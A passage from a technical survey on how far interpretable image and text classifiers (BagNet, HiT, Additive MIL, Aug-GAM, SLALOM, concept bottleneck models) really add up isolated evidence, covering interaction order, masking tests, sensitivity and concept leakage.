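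HiT computes each patch's vector from that patch alone, but each patch's weight depends on all the patches. The weights come from a *softmax*, which divides each patch's exponentiated relevance score by the total over all patches. Suppose a picture has two equally weighted patches, and the logit for "dog" is the weighted average of their dog scores. One patch shows a dog's face and has a dog score of 2, and the other shows a wall and has a dog score of 0, so the face contributes 1 to the logit. If the wall is replaced with something that also has a dog score of 0 but nine times the face's weight, the face contributes only 0.2, although its pixels haven't changed. The two patches therefore interact, and with *n* patches the shared total can make all *n* interact.

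A model like this can still be easier to check than an ordinary network. In the two-patch example, the logit is an average of isolated scores, so it can't exceed the highest score that any single patch could get. An inspector could find that limit by examining one patch at a time, even though the model doesn't have order one.

HiT's accuracy figures are the only later ones found so far for a patch-by-patch sum on ImageNet, but they don't extend BagNet's series because the weights aren't isolated. The larger version reached a top-1 accuracy of 75.0%, against 83.6% for DeiT3-B, an ordinary vision transformer. Top-1 accuracy counts only the highest-scoring class, so these figures aren't comparable with BagNet's. HiT reached 75.0% by averaging each 2 × 2 group of tokens into one between some layers. Without this pooling, accuracy was 71.5%.

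Pooling also changes what counts as an isolated part. After pooling, non-linear layers process the average of four patches, so those four can interact. The method divides the credit equally among them by convention, not because the model computes an equal split. In another version of HiT, Jeanneret and colleagues replaced the averaging with a learned 3 × 3 convolution, and accuracy rose from 65.6% to 75.9% after the same number of training rounds. They note that the convolution mixes information between tokens and makes the explanations less clear. Part of the gain may come from the extra trainable weights.

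Pathologists' slides led to a similar design. A digitised slide can measure 100,000 by 100,000 pixels, and usually has one label for the whole slide. *Multiple instance learning* (MIL) trains a model on such labels by treating the slide as a bag of tiles. Afonso, Bhawsar and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Regions of Interest in Whole Slide Images Using Multiple Instance Learning*, compared two versions. If hᵢ is the vector for tile *i*, aᵢ its attention weight and ψ a small neural network, the slide's score is

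- ψ(Σᵢ aᵢhᵢ) in attention MIL
- Σᵢ ψ(aᵢhᵢ) in Additive MIL, which Javed and colleagues proposed in 2022

Attention MIL blends the tiles before the final network, so its weights show which tiles the model used but not whether they counted for or against a diagnosis. Additive MIL scores each tile before adding the scores, which gives every tile a signed contribution. But each tile's attention weight aᵢ still comes from a softmax over all the tiles, so adding a tile to the slide can change the contribution of every other tile. Additive MIL is therefore additive in its tile scores but does not have order one over the tiles.

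Afonso and colleagues found that additive versions of multiple instance learning (MIL) performed almost as well as attention MIL on slides of breast and lung cancer, with AUCs of 0.96 and 0.97 respectively. AUC is the probability that a model ranks a random positive slide above a random negative one. A separate network first turned each tile of 512 × 512 pixels into a vector of 1,024 numbers, which the MIL model took as an input unit. Each unit therefore depended on one tile alone, but it represented 786,432 colour values.

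Zhang, Nejdl and Tang (2026), in *SAP-ViT*, go further from isolation. Their model for medical images leaves self-attention in place and adds up the patch tokens of the last layer. With eᵢ for the final token at position *i*, αᵢ for its softmax weight and W_c for the classifier's weights for class *c*, the logit is

ℓ_c = b_c + Σᵢ αᵢ W_c · eᵢ

The breakdown is exact, but both αᵢ and eᵢ can depend on the entire image. In principle, the transformer could compute the whole diagnosis and put an equal share of it in every token. The sum would still be exact, but its terms wouldn't show where the evidence was. This is the same trick as the encoder in the previous section that computes f(x) and supplies it as a coordinate.

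Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a final token doesn't stand for its own input patch, so they train a second network to estimate which input patches each influential token drew on. They call the estimate approximate and don't claim that it identifies causes. Part of the second network's training objective also pulls the estimate towards the input patch at the token's own position, so a map that highlights that patch may partly reflect the objective.

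| Model | Patch vector depends on | Weight depends on | Order one over patches? |
|---|---|---|---|
| BagNet | One window | Nothing (a fixed average) | A plain sum over overlapping windows |
| HiT | One patch, or a block after pooling | All patches | No |
| Additive MIL | One tile | All tiles | No |
| SAP-ViT | All patches | All patches | No |

Schaffer, Manor and Michaeli (2026) show in *The Explainability Illusion* that a contextualised token can be a poor description of its own location. They applied each model's final classification step to individual patch tokens and compared the tokens on the object with those in the background. The object's tokens had the higher average score for the correct class in 98.4% of images in ViT-B/16, a standard vision transformer, but in only 2.0% in CLIP-B/16, which learned to match images with captions. In CLIP-B/16, the background tokens in a picture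 of an elephant would typically score higher for "elephant" than the tokens on the animal.

The architecture doesn't determine which pattern appears. The figure was 6.4% when ViT-B/16 was trained with a different optimiser, sharpness-aware minimisation. Schaffer and colleagues also prove that a small one-layer transformer can implement the same optimal classification rule with infinitely many sets of weights, some of which produce the expected map and some the reverse. These results show that good accuracy isn't evidence that a patch token describes its patch, but they don't directly test SAP-ViT. Its classifier learned from patch tokens, while most of the classifiers in the study learned from the classification token alone.

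### Masking tests on ordinary networks

BagNet has no interactions between distant patches by design. Brendel and Bethge used the additivity equation to test whether ordinary networks have many. They divided each image into a grid of *q* × *q* patches and masked every second patch in every second row by filling it with its own average colour. This covers about a quarter of the image and leaves *q* pixels between masked patches. They then compared the change in the logit from masking all these patches together with the sum of the changes from masking each one separately. For a BagNet with the same *q*, the two numbers are equal.

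In VGG-16, the two were closely correlated for patches larger than about 30 pixels, which Brendel and Bethge take to mean that there are few interactions at that distance. Deeper and more accurate networks had more of these interactions. Brendel and Bethge also found evidence for this by masking the 100 patches of 8 × 8 pixels that BagNet-33 rated most important, about an eighth of the image. VGG-16's probability for its leading class fell to 0.19 on average, compared with 0.39 for the much deeper ResNet-152. The deeper network could apparently make more use of the rest of the image.

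The masking test can miss interactions between patches. The difference between the effect of masking patches together and the sum of their separate effects combines all interactions among two or more masked patches, so positive and negative interactions can cancel. Correlation also does not depend on scale. If masking the patches together always had exactly half the summed effect of masking them separately, the correlation would be 1, although the network would be far from additive.

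Patch size affects the result because larger patches are further apart in this layout, are fewer in number, and contain interactions that would be between patches if the patches were smaller. In a 224-pixel image, 8-pixel patches give 196 masked patches and 19,110 pairs that could interact, while 56-pixel patches give four masked patches and six pairs. So weaker interactions for larger patches don't by themselves show that distant parts of an image act separately.

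### When "order" means the amount of context

Deng, Ren and colleagues (2021), in *Discovering and Explaining the Representation Bottleneck of DNNs*, measured interactions in ordinary networks in more detail. Their results are easy to misread because they use "order" for something else. They start from two patches, *i* and *j*, and a set *S* of other patches that stay visible while all the rest are masked. Writing v(S) for the output when only the patches in *S* are visible, the interaction between *i* and *j* in that context is

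Δ(i, j, S) = v(S ∪ {i, j}) − v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S ∪ {j}) + v(S)

Δ is how much the presence of patch *j* changes the effect of patch *i*. The *multi-order interaction* I⁽ᵐ⁾(i, j) is the average of Δ over all contexts *S* that contain exactly *m* patches. The order *m* is therefore the number of visible context patches, not the number of patches that interact.

The two meanings differ even in simple cases. Deng and colleagues divided each image into a 16 by 16 grid of 256 patches. If a model contains only two-patch terms, Δ doesn't depend on the context, so the interaction has the same strength at every *m* from 0 to 254. If the model has a term that is active only when four particular patches are all visible, that term affects a pair of them only in contexts that include the other two. Those two patches are both present in about 1% of contexts that contain a tenth of the patches, 25% of those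 that contain half and 82% of those that contain nine tenths. A strong interaction at large *m* can therefore come from small terms, large ones or both.

Deng and colleagues' main finding is that interaction strength follows a U-shaped curve as more patches become visible. In AlexNet, VGG-16 and several ResNets, interactions were usually strong when less than 10% or more than 90% of the patches were visible, and weak when about half were. They estimated these strengths from 50 images per dataset, using 200 pairs of nearby patches per image and 100 random contexts for each pair and each value of *m*.

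Their explanation concerns training. The learning signal for I⁽ᵐ⁾ is an average over contexts, and if different contexts push the network's weights in unrelated directions, the pushes largely cancel. There are C(n − 2, m) possible contexts, a number that is largest when about half the patches are visible. Assuming that the pushes are independent and average to zero, Deng and colleagues show that the learning signal is proportional to

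(n − m − 1) / √C(n − 2, m)

With 256 patches, this would make the signal in the middle about 10³⁸ times weaker than the signal without any context, which is very different from the measured curves. They therefore replace *n* with a smaller effective number to match the curves, arguing that a network's internal representation has fewer dimensions than its input. The formula explains why there might be a dip but doesn't predict its depth.

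Some of the dip may also come from the measure. Deng and colleagues average Δ over contexts before they take its absolute value, so positive and negative interactions can cancel. A pair of patches could interact strongly in every half-visible image and still score close to zero. A low value in the middle therefore doesn't establish that the patches act separately.

The measured interaction also depends on the value used to mask an input. For the product x₁x₂ with both inputs equal to 1, the interaction is 1 if masking sets an input to 0, but only ¼ if masking sets it to ½. The masking value can also change how strength is distributed across values of *m*. For x₁x₂x₃ with all inputs equal to 1, masking with 0 gives the first two inputs an interaction of 0 without context and 1 with the third input visible, while masking with ½ gives ⅛ and ¼. Deng and colleagues fill masked patches with the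 average pixel value over many images, whereas Brendel and Bethge use each patch's own average colour, which removes texture but keeps the colour of the sky or a lawn. The strengths in the two studies are therefore not directly comparable.

Deng and colleagues also use a different scale, the log-odds of the correct class, log(P/(1 − P)). With more than two classes, even BagNet would generally show interactions between distant patches on this scale, as it would with probabilities. A grid of 256 patches makes each patch 14 pixels wide in a 224-pixel ImageNet photograph, but 2 pixels wide in a 32-pixel image from CIFAR-10, another dataset in the study. Ten per cent of the patches is the same fraction of the picture in both cases, but the interactions hidden inside each patch are very different.

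A follow-up, *The Interaction Bottleneck of Deep Neural Networks* (Deng, Ren and colleagues, 2025), reports the same U shape in vision transformers, in language models such as BERT, and in networks for three-dimensional shapes. Both papers also describe "low-order" networks, which are trained with a penalty on interactions that depend on 70% or more of the patches being visible. In the 2021 experiments, the accuracy of these networks ranged from 1.6 percentage points below that of normally trained ones to 2.7 points above. With 256 patches, however, the penalty still allows interactions that depend on well over a hundred other patches, so a "low-order" network can have an interaction order far above the limit of 25 for BagNet-33 over 8-pixel tiles. The accuracy results therefore do not show that image classification needs only small terms.

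## Models that add up evidence from words and tokens

The units of a text can be its characters, words or phrases. Language models use *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The same text classifier can have a different interaction order over each of these types of unit.

### "Not good" in four representations

Suppose a classifier scores how favourable a film review is. "Good" alone adds 2 to the score, "not" alone subtracts 0.5, and the phrase "not good" subtracts 2. The separate effects add up to 1.5, so the remaining −3.5 comes from the two words appearing together. This joint effect has order two when the input units are words.

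If the units are pairs of neighbouring words, "not good" is one unit and the same −3.5 is a first-order effect. The pairs overlap, as BagNet's windows do, so the separate effect of "good" in "not good enough" could be assigned to either "not good" or "good enough".

The phrase "not good" takes up eight character positions, counting the space, so its joint effect can have order eight over characters. Changing one letter can turn it into "now good" or "not food". The order can rise to ten if the classifier also checks the characters on either side to exclude "knot goodness". Even the one-word term for "good" has order up to four over characters, so a model that adds up word scores is additive only over words.

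When the inputs are tokens, the interaction order depends on the *tokeniser*, the program that splits text into tokens. GPT-4's tokeniser encodes "strawberry" as one token when it follows a space, but as three ("str", "aw" and "berry") at the start of a text. A term that recognises the word therefore has order one in the middle of a sentence and up to three at the start of a text. "Not good" is two tokens, so its joint effect has order two, as it does when the inputs are words. A tokeniser that allowed spaces inside tokens could encode the phrase as one token, which would reduce the order to one.

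### Aug-GAM: a dictionary of phrases

An *n-gram* is a sequence of *n* neighbouring words. The traditional way to handle phrases like "not good" is to give every n-gram its own coefficient and add up the coefficients of those that occur. This is difficult because there are so many possible n-grams, and most of those that occur are rare. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10¹² three-word sequences. In a dataset of reviews from the website Rotten Tomatoes, 93% of the three-word sequences in the training data appear only once.

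Singh and Gao (2022), in *Emb-GAM*, proposed using a language model to work out the coefficients. Later versions call the method Aug-GAM and then Aug-Linear. It has four steps:

1. Cut the text into words and collect all n-grams up to a chosen length.
2. Feed each n-gram by itself into BERT, a language model with about 110 million parameters, and average the resulting token vectors into one vector.
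3. Add up the vectors of all the n-grams in the text.
4. Fit a linear classifier to the sum.

With φ(xᵢ) for the vector of n-gram *i* and *w* for the classifier's weights, the logit is

β + w · Σᵢ φ(xᵢ) = β + Σᵢ w · φ(xᵢ)

BERT computes φ(xᵢ) from each n-gram in isolation, so the n-gram's contribution w · φ(xᵢ) is the same number in every text. After training, one can compute this number for every n-gram in the training data, store the results in a dictionary and discard BERT. To classify a new text, the program looks up its n-grams and adds their numbers.

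This makes some terms of very high order easy to read. "Without resorting", one of the phrases with a large positive coefficient, has 17 characters, so its term can have order 17 over character positions, but it takes up only one line of the dictionary, with one number. BagNet's patch scores are isolated too, but nobody could print them as a dictionary, because almost every new photograph contains patches not found in earlier ones. Short phrases recur much more often. The 67,349 training examples in SST-2, a dataset of film reviews, contain 13,887 different words, 72,501 pairs and 108,800 triples, so the dictionary has 195,188 entries.

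The entries need care because they overlap. In *Augmenting interpretable models with large language models during training*, Singh, Askari and colleagues (2023) report that "not bad" has a positive coefficient although "not" and "bad" both have negative ones. A text that contains "not bad" also contains both words, so the model adds all three coefficients. If these were −1 for "not", −2 for "bad" and +4 for "not bad", the phrase would contribute +1. Someone who read only the entry for the pair would overestimate its effect.

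The dictionary also covers only n-grams from the training data. BERT can supply coefficients for new ones, and these seem to be good. In a model fitted to single words and pairs, the coefficients inferred for triples had a rank correlation of 0.71 with human ratings of the same phrases, compared with 0.49 for a traditional model trained directly on triples. But once BERT supplies new coefficients, the fixed dictionary no longer describes the whole model, as it does when unseen n-grams add nothing to the prediction.

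### How accurate the dictionary is

Singh and colleagues compared Aug-GAM with a traditional n-gram model and with BERT after *fine-tuning* (further training on the task itself). The table gives percentage accuracy on sentences from financial news, two sets of film reviews, and tweets labelled by emotion.

| Model | Financial news | Rotten Tomatoes | SST-2 | Tweets | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
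| Traditional n-grams | 85.0 | 75.0 | 82.8 | 89.0 | 83.0 |
| Aug-GAM, single words only | 86.4 | 76.8 | 81.7 | 87.2 | 83.0 |
| Aug-GAM, n-grams | 92.8 | 81.6 | 86.9 | 89.5 | 87.7 |
| Fine-tuned BERT on the whole text | 98.0 | 87.5 | 92.4 | 93.6 | 92.9 |

With single words, Aug-GAM is no better on average than the traditional model. Using longer n-grams closes about half of the gap between single-word Aug-GAM and fine-tuned BERT. On SST-2, its accuracy rises from 81.7% with single words to 84% with words and pairs, and to 86.9% when cross-validation selects the n-gram length. The traditional model's accuracy levels off or falls as n-grams get longer. Singh and colleagues think this is because the traditional model must learn a separate coefficient for each n-gram, whereas Aug-GAM learns a weight vector of fixed size.

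The remaining gap of about five percentage points may come partly from words that interact at a distance. Singh and colleagues give an example from another experiment, in which they predicted brain activity from the stories a person heard. Two small brain regions seemed to respond to "says" combined with "me" or "you". N-grams handle this badly because the two words may be far apart.

The Aug-GAM results in the table also depend on using a BERT encoder already fine-tuned for each task. With BERT that lacks this fine-tuning, average accuracy falls to 78.0%, below that of the traditional n-gram model. Aug-GAM is a simple sum over n-grams, but the coefficients that make it accurate come from a network that learned the task on whole texts.

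*Explaining word embeddings with perfect fidelity* (2024) uses the individual words in a paper's abstract to predict how often other researchers will cite the paper. It fits a logistic regression to the abstract's word vectors, then scores each word as if it were the whole abstract. It can also score words that did not occur in training, as long as they have a vector.

*Additive Large Language Models for Semi-Structured Text* (2025) introduces CALM, which uses much larger units. Its inputs are records divided into text components, such as the parts of a patient's file. A shared language model encodes each component separately, a final layer turns each encoding into logits, and CALM averages the logits over the components. CALM has order one over components, but the term for a 300-word component can depend on all 300 words. Such a component will hardly ever recur word for word, so a dictionary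 of components would be useless. In this respect, CALM is closer to BagNet than to Aug-GAM.

### Why transformers don't simply add up their tokens

Aug-GAM gets its additivity by keeping n-grams apart. An ordinary transformer mixes tokens through attention, and Leemann, Fastowski and colleagues (2024), in *Attention Mechanisms Don't Learn Additive Models*, prove that under certain conditions it can't represent an additive function of them at all. By an additive function they mean

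F(t₁, …, tₙ) = b + w₁(t₁) + … + wₙ(tₙ)

where F is the log-odds of one class against the other, *b* is a constant, and the weight of a token may depend on its position. The theorem has these conditions:

- The transformer accepts texts of at least two tokens.
- At least one token has a non-zero weight at the second position or later.
- The equation has to hold for every text up to the maximum length.
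- The transformer has no positional embeddings, which are the vectors that tell a network where each token stands.

The proof uses texts that repeat one token. Attention computes a weighted average of the tokens' vectors, with weights that add up to one. Since the vectors are identical, the average and the output are the same whether the text has one token or fifty. An additive function changes when a token to which it gives non-zero weight is added, so the network can't equal it. The same argument applies to networks with several layers, because every layer receives identical vectors. The proof rules out every additive function except constants and those that depend only on the first token.

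The interaction depends on texts varying in length. If every text has exactly ten tokens and the attention weights are all equal, attention returns the sum of the ten vectors divided by ten, and a linear classifier on top of it gives an additive function. If texts can be shorter, so that a position can be empty, adding a token reduces the weight of all the others, and the tokens interact.

Real language models don't meet the conditions exactly. Most have positional embeddings, and BERT also places a special marker at the start of each text, so its input is never just one repeated token. The marker's share of the attention falls as the text gets longer, so length can affect the output this way too. Leemann and colleagues acknowledge that positional embeddings allow a transformer to distinguish lengths in theory, but argue that a network of reasonable size still could not learn to undo the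 softmax for every possible text. This argument seems weaker than the theorem, because when the attention weights are equal, the network only has to multiply an average by the number of tokens to undo it.

Their experiments are better evidence about real models. They created a vocabulary of ten words with known weights between −1.5 and 1.5, generated random texts of about 15 words, and drew each text's label from its additive log-odds. They then trained BERT, DistilBERT (a smaller BERT) and GPT-2, all with positional embeddings. For texts that repeat the word "perfect", the correct log-odds rise by 1.5 with each repetition, but the transformers' outputs stayed almost constant. Adding layers made no difference, while simple fully connected networks came close to the correct values. Such texts are extremely rare in the training data, so the test shows more about how the transformers extrapolate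 than about how they treat typical texts.

### SLALOM: every token interacts, but each has only two numbers

Leemann and colleagues propose a different simple model to describe transformers, the Softmax-Linked Additive Log Odds Model, or SLALOM. It gives each token *t* in the vocabulary a value v(t) and an importance s(t). The log-odds are a weighted average of the values:

F(t₁, …, tₙ) = Σᵢ αᵢ v(tᵢ), where αᵢ = exp(s(tᵢ)) / Σⱼ exp(s(tⱼ))

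For example, let "good" have value 2, "film" value 0 and "not" value −3. Let exp(s) be 1 for "good" and "film", and 3 for "not".

| Text | Log-odds | Contribution of "good" |
|---|---|---|
| good | 2 | 2 |
| good film | (2 + 0)/2 = 1 | 1 |
| not good film | (−9 + 2 + 0)/5 = −1.4 | 0.4 |

Adding any token to the text, even "film", whose value is zero, changes the contribution of "good". As in the vision transformers of the previous section, the shared total can make all *n* tokens interact, so SLALOM can have order *n* over tokens. Even so, its formula needs only two numbers per vocabulary item to give the output for any text.

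SLALOM is easy to bound for the same reason as HiT. A text's log-odds can't exceed the highest token value in the vocabulary, however long the text is. Interaction order would be misleading here, because the number of possible terms makes a model of order *n* look infeasible to check.

SLALOM has a higher interaction order than Aug-GAM with word pairs, but this does not make it more expressive. If "not" and "bad" both have negative values, SLALOM must give "not bad" a negative score, whereas Aug-GAM can correct the score with one positive entry for the pair. SLALOM also ignores word order, so it gives "good, not bad" and "bad, not good" the same score, while Aug-GAM can score them differently because their word pairs differ.

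| | Aug-GAM with words and pairs | SLALOM |
|---|---|---|
| Highest order over words or tokens | 2 | All of them |
| Numbers to read | One per word or pair | Two per token in the vocabulary |
| Can "not bad" be positive if both words are negative? | Yes | No |
| Upper limit on the score | Can grow with the length of the text | The highest value in the vocabulary |

If a model is a SLALOM, its token values and relative importances can be recovered from its outputs on one-token and two-token texts. A one-token text has log-odds equal to the token's value. A two-token text then gives the ratio of the two tokens' importances. In the example, "not good" has log-odds of −1.75, which is three times as close to the value of "not" as to the value of "good", so "not" must have three times the weight. Leemann and colleagues prove that 2|V| − 1 runs of the model are enough for a vocabulary of |V| tokens,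 or 59,999 runs for 30,000 tokens. They found this minimal procedure numerically unstable, so they fit the values and importances to a larger sample of outputs instead.

A transformer can implement SLALOM exactly, but a trained one generally matches it only approximately. Leemann and colleagues tested how well SLALOM predicts the change in BERT-like models' outputs when up to ten random tokens are removed from real reviews. The best version had up to 70% less squared error than the closest competing method. Most of the competing methods assign one score to each token. The best version of SLALOM is fitted separately to each review, using copies with tokens removed. Its accuracy therefore supports it as a description of the model's behaviour near that review, but SLALOM's simple upper limit does not carry over to the transformer.

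### How many words a task requires together

A model's interaction order doesn't show how much interaction its task requires, because the model may combine words unnecessarily. *Sensitivity as a Complexity Measure for Sequence Classification Tasks* (Hahn, Jurafsky and Futrell, 2021) measures the complexity of the task itself by its *sensitivity*. For a yes-or-no function of bits, the sensitivity at a string is the number of bits that would change the answer if flipped individually. Parity has the highest possible sensitivity.

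If the answer is written as +1 or −1 and all strings are equally likely, a function's average sensitivity equals the average order of its terms, where each term is weighted by its mean square and the constant has order zero. For example, the alarm that sounds only when two switches are on has sensitivity 2 when both are on, 1 when exactly one is on and 0 when both are off, so its average over the four cases is 1. Its four terms have orders 0, 1, 1 and 2 and equal mean squares, so their average order is also 1. *Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions* (2022) notes that sensitivity measures are polynomially related to the degree of a function's Fourier expansion, which for bits is the largest interaction order.

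Sensitivity needs a different definition for words, because changing one word at random usually produces nonsense. Hahn and colleagues divide a text into separate groups of words, have a language model propose plausible replacements for each group, and measure the resulting variance in the label. *Block sensitivity* is the largest sum of these variances over all possible divisions. It is roughly the number of separate places where a plausible edit could change the label. Using smaller units can't reduce it, because every division of the words is also a division of the characters.

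They estimated block sensitivity for 15 tasks, using RoBERTa, a more thoroughly trained relative of BERT, for most of the labels. Simple classification tasks, such as judging whether a review is favourable, mostly scored below three. "A gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" scored 0.93 because its adjectives support each other, so changing one rarely matters. "A painfully funny ode to bad behavior" scored 1.88 because edits in three separate places could reverse the judgement.

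The highest averages came from tasks that require reasoning, such as RTE, where the goal is to decide whether one passage implies another. In an example where a passage about Steve Jobs leaving Apple implies that he worked there, the models found five separate places where an edit could change the answer. RTE still had clearly higher sensitivity than SST-2 when human labels replaced RoBERTa's. The absolute values are probably too low, because Hahn and colleagues could examine only some of the possible groups of words. On 20 short sentences where they could examine all of them, the average rose from 1.35 to 1.59.

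Simple models also tended to do worse on tasks with higher sensitivity. Across tasks, the correlation between sensitivity and a model's improvement over always guessing the most common label was −0.71 for a model that averages word vectors and −0.82 for an LSTM, an older type of network that reads words in sequence. For RoBERTa it was −0.05. Hahn and colleagues explain the result for the averaging model with a theorem. If a model averages terms that each depend on *k* neighbouring words, its block sensitivity is at most 2L²C²k², where *C* bounds the size of the terms and *L* bounds the steepness of the function applied to the average. This bound doesn't grow with the length of the text, but it can be large if the model's weights are large.

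High sensitivity alone doesn't prove that a task needs high-order terms on the logit scale. Suppose three words each vote +1 or −1 and the label is the majority. The sum x₁ + x₂ + x₃ is an additive logit that always gives the right label. But the label itself is

(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − x₁x₂x₃)/2

which has order three, and its average sensitivity is 1.5. Sensitivity measures the label or its probability, so it picks up interactions that come only from the final threshold. For reasoning tasks such as RTE, the poor results of simple models are therefore an important part of the evidence. A threshold on a sum of word scores would not explain why models that compute such sums do badly.

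RoBERTa handles these tasks even though its last step is a simple classifier on one vector. Hahn and colleagues suggest that large pretrained models succeed partly because low-sensitivity classifiers like this one can get the answer from the models' contextualised vectors. The words still have to interact to produce those vectors.

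## Models that add up learned concepts

Almost every standard classifier ends in a linear layer. ResNet-50, for example, computes 2,048 features from a photograph, and its logit for "dog" is a weighted sum of those features plus a constant. If the features are the units, ResNet-50 has order one. Its accuracy stays the same because the network itself hasn't changed.

Order one over learned features doesn't restrict what the network can compute, because each feature can depend on all 150,528 colour values in a 224-by-224-pixel photograph and combine them in almost any way. This is a practical example of Kolmogorov's result that every continuous function is additive over suitable computed features. A sum over learned features is informative only if the features meet some further condition, such as representing something a person can name and check.

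### Concept bottleneck models

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, revived an older design that imposes this condition. An encoder *g* predicts a score for each of *k* named concepts, and a second function *f*, the head, predicts the label from those scores alone. In their main example, the encoder scores 112 concepts such as wing colour and beak shape, and the head identifies one of 200 bird species. The logit for species *y* is

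ℓ_y = b_y + Σᵢ w_{y,i} gᵢ(x)

The head has order one over the concept scores. The encoder is a deep image network with no limit on its order, so each score can depend on the whole photograph. In the paper's other example, which uses ten concepts to grade arthritis in knee X-rays, the head is a small three-layer neural network, so it can have an order above one.

A Sudoku example in *Measuring What Matters* (Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues, 2026) shows how concepts can contain interactions between inputs. A completed grid is valid if each of its nine rows, nine columns and nine blocks contains every digit once, which gives 27 yes-or-no concepts. An additive head can check the grid by counting the concepts that hold and comparing the total with 26.5. But each concept has order nine over the cells, because whether one digit fits depends on the other eight. Skirzyński and colleagues note that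 some software for AI agents has the same design, in which a language model answers fixed questions and a rule turns the answers into a decision, such as whether the agent may take its next action.

Koh and colleagues compared several ways of training the bird model. *Independent* training fits the encoder to the concept labels and trains the head on the correct concepts. *Sequential* training fits the encoder the same way but trains the head on the encoder's scores. *Joint* training fits both parts at once, minimising the label error plus λ times the concept error. If λ is zero, the concept labels have no effect, and the result is an ordinary classifier with a layer of 112 units before the output.

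| Bird model | What the linear head adds up | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | The network's usual last features | 82.7% |
| Ordinary network with a narrow layer | 112 unnamed units | 82.5% |
| Joint training | 112 units fitted to both concepts and species | 80.1% |
| Independent training | 112 units fitted to concepts only | 76.0% |
| Sequential training | 112 units fitted to concepts only | 75.7% |

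Restricting the classifier to a sum over 112 learned units reduced accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points. Accuracy fell more when training also pushed the units towards particular meanings. All five models are additive over their last units, so additivity can't explain the differences in accuracy.

### When the concepts contain the label

If the list of concepts includes "is a crow", "is a robin" and so on, the head only has to copy the encoder's output, as it does when an encoder computes f(x) and supplies it as a unit.

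The standard bird data come close to this case. Koh and colleagues found the original annotations noisy, so they replaced them with a majority vote within each species. If annotators saw black wings on more than half of the crows, every photograph of a crow gets the label "black wings", including photographs in which the wings are hidden. As a result, each species has its own fixed list of 112 answers. Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, point out that a model could recognise the species, look up its list and achieve perfect concept accuracy without examining any of the marks. (CUB is the name of the bird dataset.)

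An additive head can recover the species from such a list. For each species, it adds a point for every answer that matches that species' list and subtracts a point for every answer that doesn't. Only the correct species gets the full 112 points. The encoder can therefore do all the classification while the model keeps a linear head and perfect concept scores.

### Concept leakage

A concept score is usually continuous, so it can carry more information than a yes or no. In *concept leakage*, the scores contain information about the label that the concepts themselves don't provide. An additive head can then use interactions that the encoder has already computed.

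Suppose a species always has either a red wing or a long beak, while all other birds have both or neither. No additive function of the correct yes-or-no answers can pick out this species. Under any such function, the two birds with one mark have the same total score as the bird with both marks and the bird with neither. The first two therefore can't both be above a threshold while the last two are below it. But an encoder can make the task additive by adjusting its scores slightly:

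| Marks on the bird | "Red wing" score | "Long beak" score | Sum | Target species? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.20 | No |
| Red wing only | 0.95 | 0.45 | 1.40 | Yes |
| Long beak only | 0.45 | 0.95 | 1.40 | Yes |
| Both | 0.60 | 0.60 | 1.20 | No |

Every score is on the correct side of 0.5, so the concept accuracy is 100%. The head only adds two numbers and checks whether the sum exceeds 1.3. The encoder now computes the interaction between wing and beak, which can't be detected from the head's order or the concept accuracy.

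Joint training encourages leakage, but leakage also occurs without it, as Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) showed in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*. They removed all the 4s and 5s from a set of handwritten digits and trained an encoder to predict "is 4" and "is 5". They then trained a second network to tell odd digits from even ones using only those two scores. None of the remaining digits was a 4 or a 5, so the second network should have scored 50%, but it reached 69%. The scores apparently varied with how much each digit resembled a 4 or a 5. Because the second network was nonlinear, the experiment doesn't show how much an additive head could have extracted.

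To test this, Saralajew and colleagues trained encoders on the 112 bird concepts alone, froze them, and fitted a linear classifier to their scores. One encoder used ResNet-50, and the others used BagNets with windows of 33, 17 and 9 pixels.

| Encoder | Concept accuracy | Species accuracy of the linear classifier |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 95.8% | 72.1% |
| BagNet-33 | 90.4% | 42.8% |
| BagNet-17 | 84.0% | 32.0% |
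| BagNet-9 | 76.2% | 15.9% |

Saralajew and colleagues also trained classifiers on the original annotations of each photograph. The best, a neural network that could combine the concepts in any way, reached only 37.5% accuracy. Interactions among the annotated concepts therefore don't explain how a linear classifier reached 72.1% from ResNet-50's scores. Most of the difference probably comes from what the encoder put into the scores. They don't treat 37.5% as a strict limit, because the annotations contain errors and a network may detect degrees of evidence that yes-or-no labels leave out. They also caution that replacing ResNet-50 with a BagNet may change more than the window size.

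The BagNet versions don't have order one over image patches either. Each concept score is the highest value at any position, and taking a maximum makes the positions interact. But each score can still be traced to a single window, which isn't possible with the ResNet-50 version.

Joint training raised BagNet-33's species accuracy from 43% to 55% but lowered its concept accuracy from 90% to 71%.

### Measuring leakage

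Rounding the scores to yes or no would remove the leak in the red-wing and long-beak example. It didn't help with ResNet-50's bird scores. A linear classifier still identified 72.6% of species from the rounded scores. Under the majority-vote labels, yes-or-no answers alone can identify the species.

This is a problem for some definitions of leakage. *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) defines it as the information that continuous scores give about the label once the yes-or-no concepts are known. With majority-vote labels, this quantity is close to zero however the encoder works. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) uses mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. By its definition, a learned concept leaks if it shares more information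 with the label, or with another concept, than the correct concept does. The paper's leakage scores predict well how models respond when somebody corrects a model's concepts. But under this definition a model with yes-or-no concepts and independent training can't leak, so the definition doesn't cover concept labels that already encode the species.

*If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) proposes a test better suited to additive heads. It ranks the concepts by how strongly their correct values correlate with the label, then fits a linear classifier to the least correlated ones. If the learned scores for those concepts predict the label better than the correct values do, the scores must contain extra information. The test repeats this comparison as it adds the remaining concepts one at a time, then averages the gaps in performance.

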